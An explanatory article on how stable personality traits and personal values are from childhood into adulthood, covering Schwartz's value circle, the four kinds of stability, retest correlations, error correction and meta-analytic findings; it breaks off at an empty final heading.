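# Stability of personal values and personality from childhood into adulthood

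## What it means for a trait or a value to be stable

The stability of personality and values is the degree to which people keep the same tendencies and guiding goals as they grow older. Psychologists study it mainly by measuring the same people again after years or decades. Most of this research aims to find out whether a child's character is still there in the adult. Writers on artificial intelligence have also used the findings in debates about whether values an AI system acquires early in training will last.

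The British television series that began with *Seven Up!* in 1964 made the question of whether people stay the same familiar to a wide public. Its makers interviewed fourteen seven-year-olds, and they or their successors returned every seven years until the last film in September 2026. Dougary (2026), in *70 Up stars reflect on the end of their emotional journey*, traces the premise to a Jesuit saying that the boy of seven already shows the man. The series began as an experiment about the English class system, and nobody gave the children personality tests. One of them, Neil, was a charming boy who wanted to be an astronaut. He dropped out of university and became homeless, then served as a local councillor and later as a lay preacher. Whether he is the same person depends on whether one compares how outgoing he was at each age, where he ranked among the fourteen, or what he cared about most.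 Researchers define these comparisons separately because they can lead to different conclusions about the same life.

### Traits and values

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way, such as being organised or anxious. Most studies use five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Open people are curious, inventive and drawn to art. Conscientious people work hard and control themselves. Extraverted people are outgoing and assertive, and agreeable people are kind, trusting and cooperative. Neuroticism is a tendency to be tense, moody and easily angered, and researchers often score it in reverse, as emotional stability. One common questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory 2, has 60 short statements, 12 for each trait, and people rate how much they agree with each on a five-point scale.

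A personal value is a broad goal that a person considers important and uses as a guide, such as security or helping others. The same word can name both a trait and a value, and Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness to show the difference. Someone with the trait tends to act kindly, while someone with the value considers it important to be kind but may still snap at colleagues and regret it.

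Traits and values tend to go together. Kind people, for example, usually care about kindness. Some psychologists, including Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, regard values as expressions of underlying traits. Some evidence supports this view, since traits predict a person's later values better than values predict later traits. But values are more closely related than traits to religiosity and to how people vote, while traits are more closely related to well-being. If values were only traits under another name, it would be hard to explain why they predict votes better. Most researchers therefore measure the two separately, and a finding about the stability of one does not necessarily hold for the other.

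### Schwartz's circle of values

Most research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Attitudes and norms, by contrast, usually concern a particular action or object. Schwartz derives ten basic values from what people need biologically, what they need to coordinate with each other, and what groups need to survive. The ten values fall into four broader groups, with one value on the border between two of them.

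| Higher-order group | Basic values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others), tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
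| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | hedonism (pleasure) |

Schwartz arranges these values in a circle. The further apart two values lie, the harder it is to serve both with the same action. Achievement and power are neighbours because someone who pursues personal success often gains status too. Stimulation lies far from tradition because someone who seeks novelty is likely to undermine old customs. Among the broader groups of values, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence.

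If the circle is right, and an opinion goes most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave priority to conformity and tradition, which are neighbours on the circle, agreed less, and those who stressed universalism or hedonism agreed more. Schwartz reports evidence for the overall structure from 67 nations. It is harder to establish whether the ten values cover everything that people value. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the list lacked, and the additions fitted into the existing ten. Schwartz regards this as consistent with a complete list but grants that no test could settle the matter.

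People differ mostly in their value priorities, the order of importance in which they place the different values. Plain rating scales capture this poorly, because people tend to mark almost every value as somewhat or very important. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from all their scores. Lake and colleagues instead showed people 21 sets of five values and had them pick the most and the least important in each set. Both methods produce relative scores, so one value can't rise unless another falls. The circle also gives a theoretical reason to expect that people who come to care more about tradition will, on average, come to care less about stimulation. Psychologists chose the Big Five traits to be as independent of one another as possible, so we can infer little about how open people are from how conscientious they are, and we have no similar reason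 to expect one trait to fall when another rises.

### Four ways to be the same

To compare a trait across decades, researchers must measure the same trait at both ages, even though it can look very different in a child and an adult. Noba's textbook module *Personality Stability and Change* uses shyness as an example. A shy toddler clings to a parent in a crowd and cries when the parent leaves, while a shy adult avoids eye contact and seems aloof at parties. A researcher who measured shyness by crying at both ages would conclude that it disappears. Researchers therefore need a theory of how a trait shows itself at each age before they can link childhood behaviour to adult behaviour.

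Suppose that problem solved, and take five invented people who complete a test of conscientiousness at ages 10 and 40.

| | Score at 10 | Score at 40 | Change | Rank at 10 | Rank at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 20 | 32 | +12 | 5th | 5th |
| Bram | 25 | 36 | +11 | 4th | 4th |
| Carla | 30 | 40 | +10 | 3rd | 3rd |
| Deniz | 35 | 44 | +9 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Emil | 40 | 48 | +8 | 1st | 1st |
| **Average** | **30** | **40** | **+10** | | |

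Rank-order stability is how well people keep their position relative to one another on a trait or value. Researchers report it as a correlation between two occasions. Suppose five people are measured at ages 10 and 40, and all of them become more conscientious but their order stays the same. Their rank-order stability is perfect, with a rank correlation of 1.

The table also shows a large mean-level change, which is a rise or fall in a group's average. Researchers usually express it in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. The scores at age 10 have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a rise of 10 points is about 1.4 standard deviations. Noba compares this to running. The average 35-year-old runs five kilometres in less time than the average 55-year-old, but people who are fast for their age in their thirties may well be fast for their age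 in their fifties.

Now let the same five children grow up differently.

| | Score at 10 | Score at 40 | Change | Rank at 10 | Rank at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 20 | 35 | +15 | 5th | 2nd |
| Bram | 25 | 20 | −5 | 4th | 5th |
| Carla | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3rd | 3rd |
| Deniz | 35 | 40 | +5 | 2nd | 1st |
| Emil | 40 | 25 | −15 | 1st | 4th |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **0** | | |

A researcher who looked only at the average would report that nothing had changed in thirty years. But the children's ranking did not persist into adulthood. The correlation between the two columns of scores is exactly 0, so knowing a child's score at 10 doesn't help predict the adult's score.

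The third kind of stability concerns individual change, which is how much one person's score rises or falls. The change column shows that Carla's score stayed the same and Emil's dropped by 15 points. Individual changes also differed in the first table, ranging from 8 to 12 points, though everyone's score moved in the same direction.

Profile stability, the fourth kind, is how well one person's pattern of high and low scores across several traits or values is kept over time, without comparison to other people. Suppose Carla ranks benevolence first at age 10, followed by security, achievement and power, and has the same order at 40. Her profile is fully stable, but her rank among her contemporaries may still have changed, for example because the others came to care much more about security. Most people in most societies place benevolence well above power, so even two strangers' profiles will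 often resemble each other. Part of the match between Carla's two profiles may therefore come from preferences she shares with nearly everyone.

### How to read a correlation

Rank-order stability is expressed as a correlation, usually written *r*. To calculate it, researchers multiply each person's distance from the group average on the first occasion by the same person's distance on the second, both measured in standard deviations, and then average the products. The product is positive for people who are on the same side of the average both times and negative for people who switch sides. In the second table, the positive products of Bram and Deniz cancel the negative products of Aisha and Emil, and Carla, who is at the average, contributes nothing, so the correlation is zero. Because the calculation uses only distances from each occasion's own average, the correlation stays the same if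 everyone's score rises by the same amount. Measurement error generally lowers the correlation, even when nobody has changed.

An average of products is not something most people can picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived a way to turn it into a probability. It assumes that the scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, on both occasions and jointly. The chance that a person in the upper half the first time is in the upper half again the second time is then

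1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

The formula follows from geometry. The population can be pictured as a round cloud of points on a sheet of paper, densest in the middle, and the two occasions as arrows from the centre, with an angle θ between them such that cos θ = *r*. A person's score on each occasion is how far their point lies along that occasion's arrow. If the arrows coincide, the two scores are identical and *r* is 1; if they are at right angles, *r* is 0. The people above average on one occasion fill the half of the sheet that its arrow points towards. The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π − θ, so a fraction (π − θ)/2π of the population is above average both times. Dividing this by the half of the population that was above average to begin with gives 1 − θ/π, which is equivalent to the formula.

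Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, tabulates the results:

| Correlation | .00 | .10 | .20 | .30 | .40 | .50 | .60 | .70 | .80 | .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in the upper half | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 67% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 86% |

If scores from two measurements correlate at .30, about 60 of every 100 people in the upper half the first time are still there the second time, where chance alone would keep 50. With a correlation of .70, about 75 stay. The same percentages give the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who scored higher the first time also scores higher the second time. For comparison, *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) uses Karl Pearson's 1896 data on the heights of fathers and sons. The correlation there was .40, so a father of above-average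 height had a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height.

Staying in the upper half is a lenient standard for stability, because someone can fall from the 95th percentile to the 55th and still meet it. Stricter cut-offs give lower percentages. Liu and colleagues give the example of an American college admission test and the US military's aptitude test, which correlate at .767. Applicants who score above 22 (a little above the national average) on the admission test have an 83% chance of reaching the upper half on the military test and a 43% chance of reaching the top fifth.

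### The four measures in one group of teenagers

Few studies report all four kinds of stability for the same people. Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, did so for 234 Spanish pupils who took a Big Five test at 12 and again at 15. Their fifth type, a precondition for the other four, is that the traits show the same pattern of correlations at both ages. This was the case, though less clearly for openness.

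The change in a trait's average level and the rank-order correlation cannot be calculated from each other. Average conscientiousness fell steeply between ages 12 and 15, by 0.81 standard deviations. Its rank-order correlation was .45, so a pupil in the more conscientious half at 12 had roughly a 65% chance of being in that half at 15.

To study individual change, the team divided each pupil's change in score by the variation that measurement error alone would produce, and counted only changes too large to be explained by that error. By this standard, 33% of the pupils had become less conscientious and 2% more so. Neuroticism showed a milder, real-world version of the pattern in the second table above, with 12% of the pupils going down and 10% going up while the average hardly moved.

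The results for profiles depend on the method. When the team correlated each pupil's five scores at 12 with their five scores at 15, half of the pupils had a correlation above .58, while 6% had a negative one, meaning that their pattern had partly reversed. A second method, which looked for changes in the overall height, spread and shape of each profile, classed about 90% of the pupils as stable. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the team set each cut-off so that 5% of simulated people who had not changed would cross it, and between 4% and 6% of the real pupils did. The method therefore detected about as much change as it would have in a group where nobody had changed, even though a third of the pupils became measurably less conscientious over the same three years.

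## From fixed character to a measured rate of change, 1890 to 1999

The American psychologist William James wrote the best-known statement of the belief in fixed character in 1890. In a chapter on habit, he wrote that most people's character has "set like plaster" by the age of thirty and never softens again.

James thought the nervous system grows to fit the way a person uses it. A beginner at fencing has to choose every movement, but with practice the feeling of one movement triggers the next. He believed conduct hardens in the same way. His evidence included a discharged soldier who dropped his dinner in the gutter when a joker shouted "Attention!", and old prisoners who asked to go back after their release. He thought accents and gestures settle before twenty, and professional and intellectual habits between twenty and thirty.

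These are anecdotes, and many of them concern manners and skills, which may well become fixed earlier or later than a tendency to be anxious or kind. James had no measurements of the same people at two ages. His phrase still became the usual label for the view that adult personality doesn't change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) write in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* that decades of research have refuted this view.

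### The challenge to traits

In the 1920s psychologists began to check whether children behave consistently from one situation to another. Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals and how often he played alone. If being outgoing is a trait, the boys who were most outgoing in one situation should also have been among the most outgoing in others. But the average correlation between situations was only about .14, so a boy in the more outgoing half in one situation had a 54% chance of being in the more outgoing half in another. The result surprised Newcomb so much that he eventually moved into social psychology.

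Walter Mischel reviewed this study and many similar ones in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Correlations between people's traits and their behaviour seemed to go no higher than about .30. Many psychologists took the book to mean that situations explain behaviour better than traits do, and they argued about which mattered more until the early 1980s. Mischel's own position was less sweeping. Looking back on the dispute in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) objects mainly to describing people with broad adjectives that leave out the situation. He imagines one man who is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, and another who does the reverse. Their average aggressiveness is the same, so a trait score would not show the difference between them.

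Some trait researchers replied that a single situation is a poor sample of anyone's behaviour. When they averaged behaviour over many situations, they found consistent differences in how sociable or punctual people were. A personality questionnaire relies on a similar average, since it asks people how they usually behave.

Long-term studies offered another reply. If trait scores reflected only the situations people were in, people's rankings relative to one another should change as they moved house, changed jobs and made new friends. A ranking that lasted for decades would suggest that something about the people themselves was stable. But their surroundings might have been stable too, and Asendorpf complains in *Beyond stability* (1992) that researchers had rarely studied how stable people's environments were.

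Long-term stability is also compatible with Mischel's findings. He and Philip Peake observed how conscientious college students were in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. A student could be more conscientious than most in one kind of situation and less so in another, yet behave consistently in each over the semester. Evidence that a trait lasts for decades is therefore a much better guide to a person's usual behaviour than to what that person will do in a particular place.

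### Costa and McCrae's adults

Paul Costa and Robert McCrae became the leading advocates of the view that personality is stable in adulthood. In 1988 they reported on 983 self-descriptions and 167 ratings by spouses, from a study of men and women aged 21 to 96. People largely kept their rank on all five traits when they described themselves, and on the three traits that their spouses had rated both times. The spouses' ratings matter because people might describe themselves the same way twice out of habit. Costa and McCrae found a few small declines with age, such as in how active people were, but a further analysis did not confirm them.

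They came to believe that traits mature from within, somewhat as the body does, and change little after about thirty. On this view, a divorce or a new job may greatly change a person's life but have little effect on their traits. *Personality at midlife* (2000), a study from the same research programme, tested this by measuring 2,274 men and women in their forties twice, six to nine years apart. The researchers had expected correlations of no more than about .60 between the two measurements, but every trait exceeded that. Neuroticism, extraversion and openness fell slightly, as predicted. Conscientiousness also fell slightly, although the researchers had predicted a rise.

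The life events that participants recalled had very little influence on their traits, though changes of job or marital status had some effect. The study is good evidence that people in their forties keep their rank on these traits over several years. It doesn't show whether their characters were fixed by thirty, since it began when they were about forty, or how much they still resembled themselves as children.

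### Correcting for measurement error

Even a correlation of .60 may understate how stable people are, since measurement error lowers it. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* traces the standard account of this problem to the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 treated each score as a true score plus a random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores (the square of their standard deviation) that comes from true differences between people. If the reliability is .80, the true differences account for 80% of the variance and error for 20%.

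Random errors on two occasions are unrelated, so on average they don't make people's scores vary together. They do make the scores on each occasion more spread out, and a correlation is calculated relative to that spread. The standard deviation of the true scores equals the standard deviation of the observed scores times the square root of the reliability. The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability on each occasion. Rearranging this gives the correction for unreliability:

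true correlation = *r* / √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2)

Suppose a test has a reliability of .64 in a group of children and .81 when the same people are adults, and their childhood and adult scores correlate at .36. Dividing .36 by the square root of .64 × .81, which is .72, corrects for measurement error and gives a correlation of .50. A child who scores in the upper half has a 62% chance of scoring there again as an adult, and the chance rises to 67% when measurement error is removed from both scores.

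The correction matters most for young children, because tests usually measure them less reliably than adults. Asendorpf notes that in most cases stability still increases with age after this correction. But the correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate it uses. One common estimate is based on how closely a person's answers to different questions in a test agree. A bad mood on the day of the test may shift all the answers together, making the test look more reliable than it is.

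### Heise's three measurements

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a way to estimate reliability from the retests themselves, provided that researchers measure people at least three times. The method assumes that reliability stays the same and that change accumulates. If the true correlation is *s*₁ between the first and second measurements and *s*₂ between the second and third, then between the first and third it should be *s*₁ × *s*₂. Measurement error lowers each observed correlation by the same factor, the reliability:

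*r*₁₂ = reliability × *s*₁

*r*₂₃ = reliability × *s*₂

*r*₁₃ = reliability × *s*₁ × *s*₂

Multiplying the first two equations gives reliability² × *s*₁ × *s*₂. Dividing that by the third leaves

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

In *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack applied this to the Midlife in the United States study (MIDUS), which measured the same adults three times at intervals of about ten years. For neuroticism, the correlation was .78 over the first interval, .80 over the second and .72 over the full twenty years. Without error, the twenty-year correlation should have been .78 × .80, or .62. It was higher because error lowers the twenty-year figure once but the product twice. The formula gives a reliability of .624/.72 = .87, and dividing .72 by .87 gives a true twenty-year correlation of .83.

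For the other four traits, the corrected correlations over twenty years ranged from .84 for openness to .92 for extraversion and conscientiousness. Schimmack had first used a statistical model to remove some of the error in individual questions, so a raw questionnaire score would have a reliability below .87.

Three correlations are just enough to solve for three unknowns, which leaves none to test the assumptions. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor departures from the assumed process of change can bias the reliability estimate badly. Estimates also vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. The method is therefore likely to work worst when people change most, such as in childhood.

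### Conley's annual rate

If change accumulates steadily, a single number can describe it. In 1984 the psychologist James Conley fitted a simple formula to the results of 60 longitudinal studies, most of them much shorter than an adult life:

observed correlation = reliability × (annual stability)ⁿ

where *n* is the retest interval, the number of years between the two measurements. Annual stability is the true correlation over one year. Conley estimated it at .98 for extraversion and neuroticism. For people's opinions of themselves and their lives, mainly measures of life satisfaction, he put it at .93. His figure for intelligence is .99 in Schimmack's account and .995 in Asendorpf's.

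Small yearly losses in stability become large over decades. The true correlation halves about every 34 years at an annual stability of .98 and every 69 years at .99. The table shows the formula's predictions, using a reliability of .80 for the observed trait scores.

| Years between tests | Traits, observed (.80 × .98ⁿ) | Traits, without error (.98ⁿ) | Intelligence, without error (.99ⁿ) | Life satisfaction, without error (.93ⁿ) |
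|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .78 | .98 | .99 | .93 |
| 10 | .65 | .82 | .90 | .48 |
| 40 | .36 | .45 | .67 | .05 |
| 50 | .29 | .36 | .61 | .03 |

In Conley's model, adults can be very stable from one year to the next and still change a great deal over a lifetime. A person who was truly in the upper half on a trait has an 80% chance of still being there after ten years and a 62% chance after fifty.

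The formula fits the longest studies Conley had fairly well. For neuroticism, Asendorpf sets the reliability at .90 and predicts correlations of .61 over 19 years and .36 over 45 years. The actual correlations were .62 and .33. The same settings fit extraversion less well, where the correlation was .65 after 19 years but only .26 after 45. The questionnaire had changed during the longer interval, which may have lowered both observed 45-year correlations.

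For intelligence, Asendorpf's annual stability of .995 fits the evidence better than .99. Schimmack cites a correlation of .67 between test scores at ages 11 and 70. With a perfect test, an annual stability of .99 would produce a correlation of only .55 over those 59 years, while .995 would produce .74, which measurement error could easily reduce to .67.

In Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021), Schimmack applies the formula to a study older than Conley's. The psychologist E. Lowell Kelly recruited engaged couples in the 1930s and sent them questionnaires again twenty years later. One questionnaire measured six values, including religious, political and aesthetic ones. Scores for religious values correlated at .75 over one year and .60 over twenty. Reliability affects both figures equally, so dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves 19 years of change. The annual stability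 is (.60/.75)^(1/19), or .988, which implies a true correlation of .89 over ten years. Social values changed most, with a ten-year correlation of .67. The two personality traits Kelly measured, self-confidence and sociability, had ten-year correlations of .84 and .75, within the range of the values. Kelly's couples were a selective group who had lived through a world war, but their results give no evidence that values are generally less stable than traits in adults.

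Estimates of annual stability can vary widely between studies. Schimmack recalculated the figure for neuroticism from samples of more than 100 people and got results from .73 to .99. One extraversion study yielded a figure above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The weighted averages were .97 for neuroticism and .99 for extraversion, close to Conley's .98.

The MIDUS data gave annual stabilities above .99 for most of the Big Five. In a comment on Replication Index, Conley suggested that these estimates were too high because people had answered the same questionnaire each time, whereas his model was meant for comparable but different ones. Small differences in annual stability become large over decades. After fifty years, an annual stability of .98 leaves a true correlation of .36, compared with .61 for an annual stability of .99.

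### Where a constant rate fails

Conley's formula implies that all differences between people eventually fade. With a yearly stability of .98, the true correlation would be .13 after a century and .02 after two. Nobody lives long enough to test this directly, and in some later models stability levels off above zero.

The formula also assumes the same rate of change at every age, which is a more serious problem for studying children. Conley estimated that rate from adults. Asendorpf reports that the correlation between children's intelligence scores one year apart rose from .74 at ages two to three to .90 at ages eight to nine, before correction for error. Personality also seems to become more stable with age. Schimmack compared the two intervals of a study that followed students through four years of college and then to about age 40. After correction for error, the Big Five had an average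 annual stability of .908 during college and .976 afterwards.

As a hypothetical example, if the college rate held from age 10 to 20 and the later rate from 20 to 50, the true correlation between a trait at 10 and at 50 would be .908¹⁰ × .976³⁰, or about .18. Conley's adult rate would give .45 over the same forty years. A child in the upper half at 10 would have a 56% chance of being in the upper half at 50 with the first correlation, and a 65% chance with the second.

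## Pooled studies since 2000: how the ranking of people settles with age

A study of college students can't show how stability changes over a lifetime, so researchers combine the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. In *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 3,217 retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies.

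### The rise with age

The studies had used very different retest intervals, and correlations fall as the interval grows. If researchers had mostly retested children after two years and adults after ten, a plain average at each age would have made children look too stable. Roberts and DelVecchio therefore used regression to estimate how the correlation depends on age for a fixed interval of 6.7 years.

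| Age | Correlation over 6.7 years | Chance of staying in the upper half | Annual stability, if reliability is .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | .31 | 60% | .87 |
| College years | .54 | 68% | .94 |
| 30 | .64 | 72% | .97 |
| 50 to 70 | .74 | 77% | .99 |

The correlations are theirs. The percentages come from Dunlap's formula and the last column from Conley's, with an assumed reliability.

Less precise tests for children do not seem to explain this rise. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, reanalysed these studies and found an average reliability of .72, with no difference between age groups. The true figure must be somewhat higher for the oldest group, because their retest correlation was .74 and measurement error should keep that correlation below the reliability. The rise also isn't explained by adults describing themselves while parents or teachers describe children,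 since self-descriptions were no more stable than other people's ratings.

Studies of small children often measure temperament, meaning early differences in such things as activity and fearfulness. Roberts and DelVecchio found temperament less stable than adult traits, so the figure of .31 may partly reflect a difference between temperament and personality as well as between children and adults.

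The results contradict the claim that people's ranking is fixed by thirty. The retest correlation was .64 at that age and kept rising for about another twenty years. If people's true ranking stopped changing at thirty, the correlation would already be as high as the reliability of the tests allowed. People in their thirties still change rank more than people in their fifties do. Costa and McCrae were right that adults are much more stable than children, and most of the rise is over by thirty, but it is gradual, with no abrupt change at that age.

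Evidence suggests that people's rankings on cognitive ability are more stable than their rankings on personality traits. In *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, Breit and colleagues (2024) pooled 205 studies of 87,408 people and found a correlation of .76 over five years at age 20. Under the assumptions in the table above, the five-year correlation for personality traits in the college years would be about .60. Yet when Wright and colleagues asked laypeople how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, they rated every Big Five trait as changing less than cognitive ability, health or life satisfaction. They may have been thinking of how much abilities grow and decline on average, rather than of rankings.

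### Two curves through the same points

We can't infer from a correlation over seven years how stable the ranking of people is over fifty. Costa and McCrae had based their case for adult stability on a set of retest correlations that averaged about .65. Fraley and Roberts plotted these against the retest interval and could draw two quite different curves through them. One fell towards zero as the interval grew, as in Conley's formula. The other levelled off at about .55, which would mean that some part of the ranking is permanent.

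To see which curve was more plausible, they sorted the collected correlations into a grid, with the age at the first test along one side and the age at the retest along the other. These are the results for neuroticism in children first tested at age 1:

| Age at retest | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | .30 | .22 | .22 | .13 | .14 | .12 | .18 |
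| Corrected for reliability of .72 | .42 | .31 | .31 | .18 | .19 | .17 | .25 |

The correlation drops quickly in the first few years and then hardly changes between ages 5 and 20. If it had kept falling at its early pace, it would have been close to zero by age 15.

The grid has large gaps, however. For example, no study had followed children from age 8 to age 30. Some of the filled cells also look unreliable. The correlation for neuroticism was −.23 between ages 4 and 18 but .36 between ages 4 and 20. Small samples are a more likely explanation for this difference than anything that happens to people between 18 and 20.

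### Why the correlation stops falling

Fraley and Roberts explained the levelling-off with a model of three processes. Chance events, such as losing a job when a company shrinks, push people up or down the ranking. People and their surroundings also influence each other. For example, a distrustful person may choose untrustworthy partners, whose behaviour then confirms the distrust. Finally, a constant factor pulls each person towards the same level year after year. This factor might be genetic or a lasting feature of the person's surroundings, and the model's predictions would be the same in either case.

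The model updates each person once a year:

trait now = *a* × trait last year + *c* × surroundings last year + *e* × constant + chance

surroundings now = *b* × surroundings last year + *d* × trait last year + chance

All quantities are in standard deviations. "Surroundings" means how strongly a person's circumstances encourage the trait. In the best fit to the neuroticism data, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were .35 and *e* was .33. The researchers had no data on anyone's surroundings, so they had to assume that *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were equal.

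Suppose a bad year at school makes a child more anxious than usual. A year later, .35 of the extra anxiety remains in the child, and another .35 has passed into the surroundings, perhaps because the child now avoids other children. Together, trait and surroundings retain .70 of the effect each year, so after ten years only .70¹⁰, or about 3%, is left. The constant factor, by contrast, acts every year, so its influence builds up until each year's addition equals what fades.

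Over a long interval, the constant factor is therefore the only thing that still links the two scores. The correlation between them is the trait's correlation with the constant at the first test multiplied by its correlation with the constant at the second. At age 1 the constant has acted only once, and the trait's correlation with it is .33. This rises towards a limit of .715, found by setting this year's correlations equal to last year's and solving the two equations. For a child first tested at age 1, the long-run correlation is .33 × .715, or about .24. The same calculation for other ages gives:

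| Age at first test | Trait's correlation with the constant | Long-run correlation, without error | Long-run correlation, observed (reliability .72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | .24 | .17 |
| 2 | .45 | .32 | .23 |
| 5 | .62 | .45 | .32 |
| 10 | .70 | .50 | .36 |
| 20 | .71 | .51 | .37 |

Without the constant factor, every number in the last two columns would be zero. Chance events would slowly erase the original ranking, and people's exchange with their surroundings would only delay this.

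Researchers often cite a lower figure for teenagers. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model puts the long-run observed correlation at about .20 when the first test is in adolescence, ranging from .18 for openness to .36 for conscientiousness. The 2005 article gives a plateau of .20 to .30 for children first tested at age 1, and its fitted values for neuroticism imply about .36 for teenagers. The .20 figure is closer to the .23 that Damian and colleagues found in their own fifty-year study. With a correlation of .20, a teenager in the upper half has a 56% chance of being there decades later, and with .36 the chance is 62%.

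### How well the model fits

Fraley and Roberts tested each process by removing it from the model and refitting the model. They measured fit by the typical difference between the predicted correlations and the observed ones, which they had corrected for measurement error.

| Version of the model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All three processes | .19 |
| Without exchange between person and surroundings | .21 |
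| Without the constant factor | .25 |
| Without chance events | .48 |

The last row counts against a theory McCrae and his colleagues proposed in 2000, that the environment has no influence on basic traits. If only a constant factor were at work, people's ranking would never change, and all the corrected correlations would be 1. The evidence for the constant factor is weaker but still fairly good, since the model without it can't reproduce the levelling-off. The evidence for exchange is weak, because the model fits almost as well without it. Even the full model's predictions were typically off by .19, a large error when many of the correlations are below .50.

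The model can also explain why stability rises with age, even if people's traits don't become harder to change. The constant factor has had little time to influence young children's traits, so early rankings predict later ones poorly. But with the fitted values this process is nearly complete by age ten, while stability in the pooled data keeps rising into the twenties at least, so something else must contribute to the later rise. Fraley and Roberts kept the strength of each influence the same at all ages for simplicity, and allowing it to vary could give a better fit.

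### How much of a trait never changes?

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, proposed a simpler model for pooling retest correlations. They divide the differences between people into measurement error, a part that never changes and a part that changes gradually. The model uses reliability and two other numbers, which *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, a later study of people's willingness to take risks, defines as follows. Change is the share of the reliable differences that is open to change. The stability of change is how much of that changing part carries over from one year to the next. For a retest interval of *n* years, this gives

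observed correlation = reliability × (1 − change + change × stabilityⁿ)

If the share open to change is 1, the equation becomes Conley's formula. If it is less than 1, the correlation levels off at reliability × (1 − share open to change).

This method may overstate the part that never changes, because very slow change looks like no change in a short study. The table compares Conley's formula, at an annual stability of .98, with a hypothetical trait of which 60% never changes and the other 40% has an annual stability of .94. Both columns leave out measurement error.

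| Years between tests | Everything changes slowly | 60% never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .98 | .98 |
| 5 | .90 | .89 |
| 10 | .82 | .82 |
| 20 | .67 | .72 |
| 50 | .36 | .62 |

No realistic study could tell the two apart over the first ten years, though they differ enormously after fifty. Most published correlations cover short intervals. Replication Index shows this with Conley's collection, where studies of ten years or more are rare. An estimate of the unchanging share from such data depends heavily on assuming that the share exists.

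Lasting habits in how people answer questionnaires may also make the estimated share too high, even when the interval is long. If someone tends to agree with almost any statement at both 30 and 50, the model counts that habit as part of an unchanging trait.

In Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), Schimmack complains that the best evidence on personality change comes from a meta-analysis that combined small studies with different measures and populations. He prefers the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large representative survey that has included a 15-question Big Five test since 2005. Using the same questions at every age removes one source of confusion, but the panel will take decades to provide intervals as long as those in the last row of the table.

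### A plateau at twenty-five or a peak in midlife

In *Personality Stability and Change*, Bleidorn, Schwaba and colleagues (2022) repeated the work of 2000 with entirely different studies, all published since 2005. Their analysis of rank-order stability covered 189 samples and 178,503 people, more than three times the 50,207 people in Fraley and Roberts's reanalysis. The older studies were often small and used measures only loosely related to the Big Five.

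Stability again rose steeply through childhood and adolescence, the same years in which people on average became more mature. But Bleidorn and colleagues found little evidence of a further rise after 25, whereas in the 2000 analysis the correlation rose by another .10 between age 30 and the fifties. If the newer result is right, James was wrong that character sets like plaster, but he was close about the age at which people stop becoming more stable.

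Another large analysis from the same year reached a different conclusion. In *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five Across the Life Span*, Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) used two national panels, with 15,465 people in Australia and 21,777 in Germany. Each panel had measured personality four times, so the team could calculate stability over four, eight and twelve years. In Australia, stability clearly rose until midlife and declined after 50. The German results were more mixed but generally showed the same upside-down U.

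Specht, Egloff and Schmukle (2011) had earlier studied 14,718 people from the German panel and found that stability peaked between 40 and 60 for every trait except conscientiousness. The German half of the later study uses the same survey, so the two findings aren't independent. Brandt (2022) also lists Anusic and Schimmack's pooled analysis among the works that support a midlife peak. But Seifert and colleagues acknowledge that a recent study with several improvements in method found no such peak.

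### What could explain the disagreement

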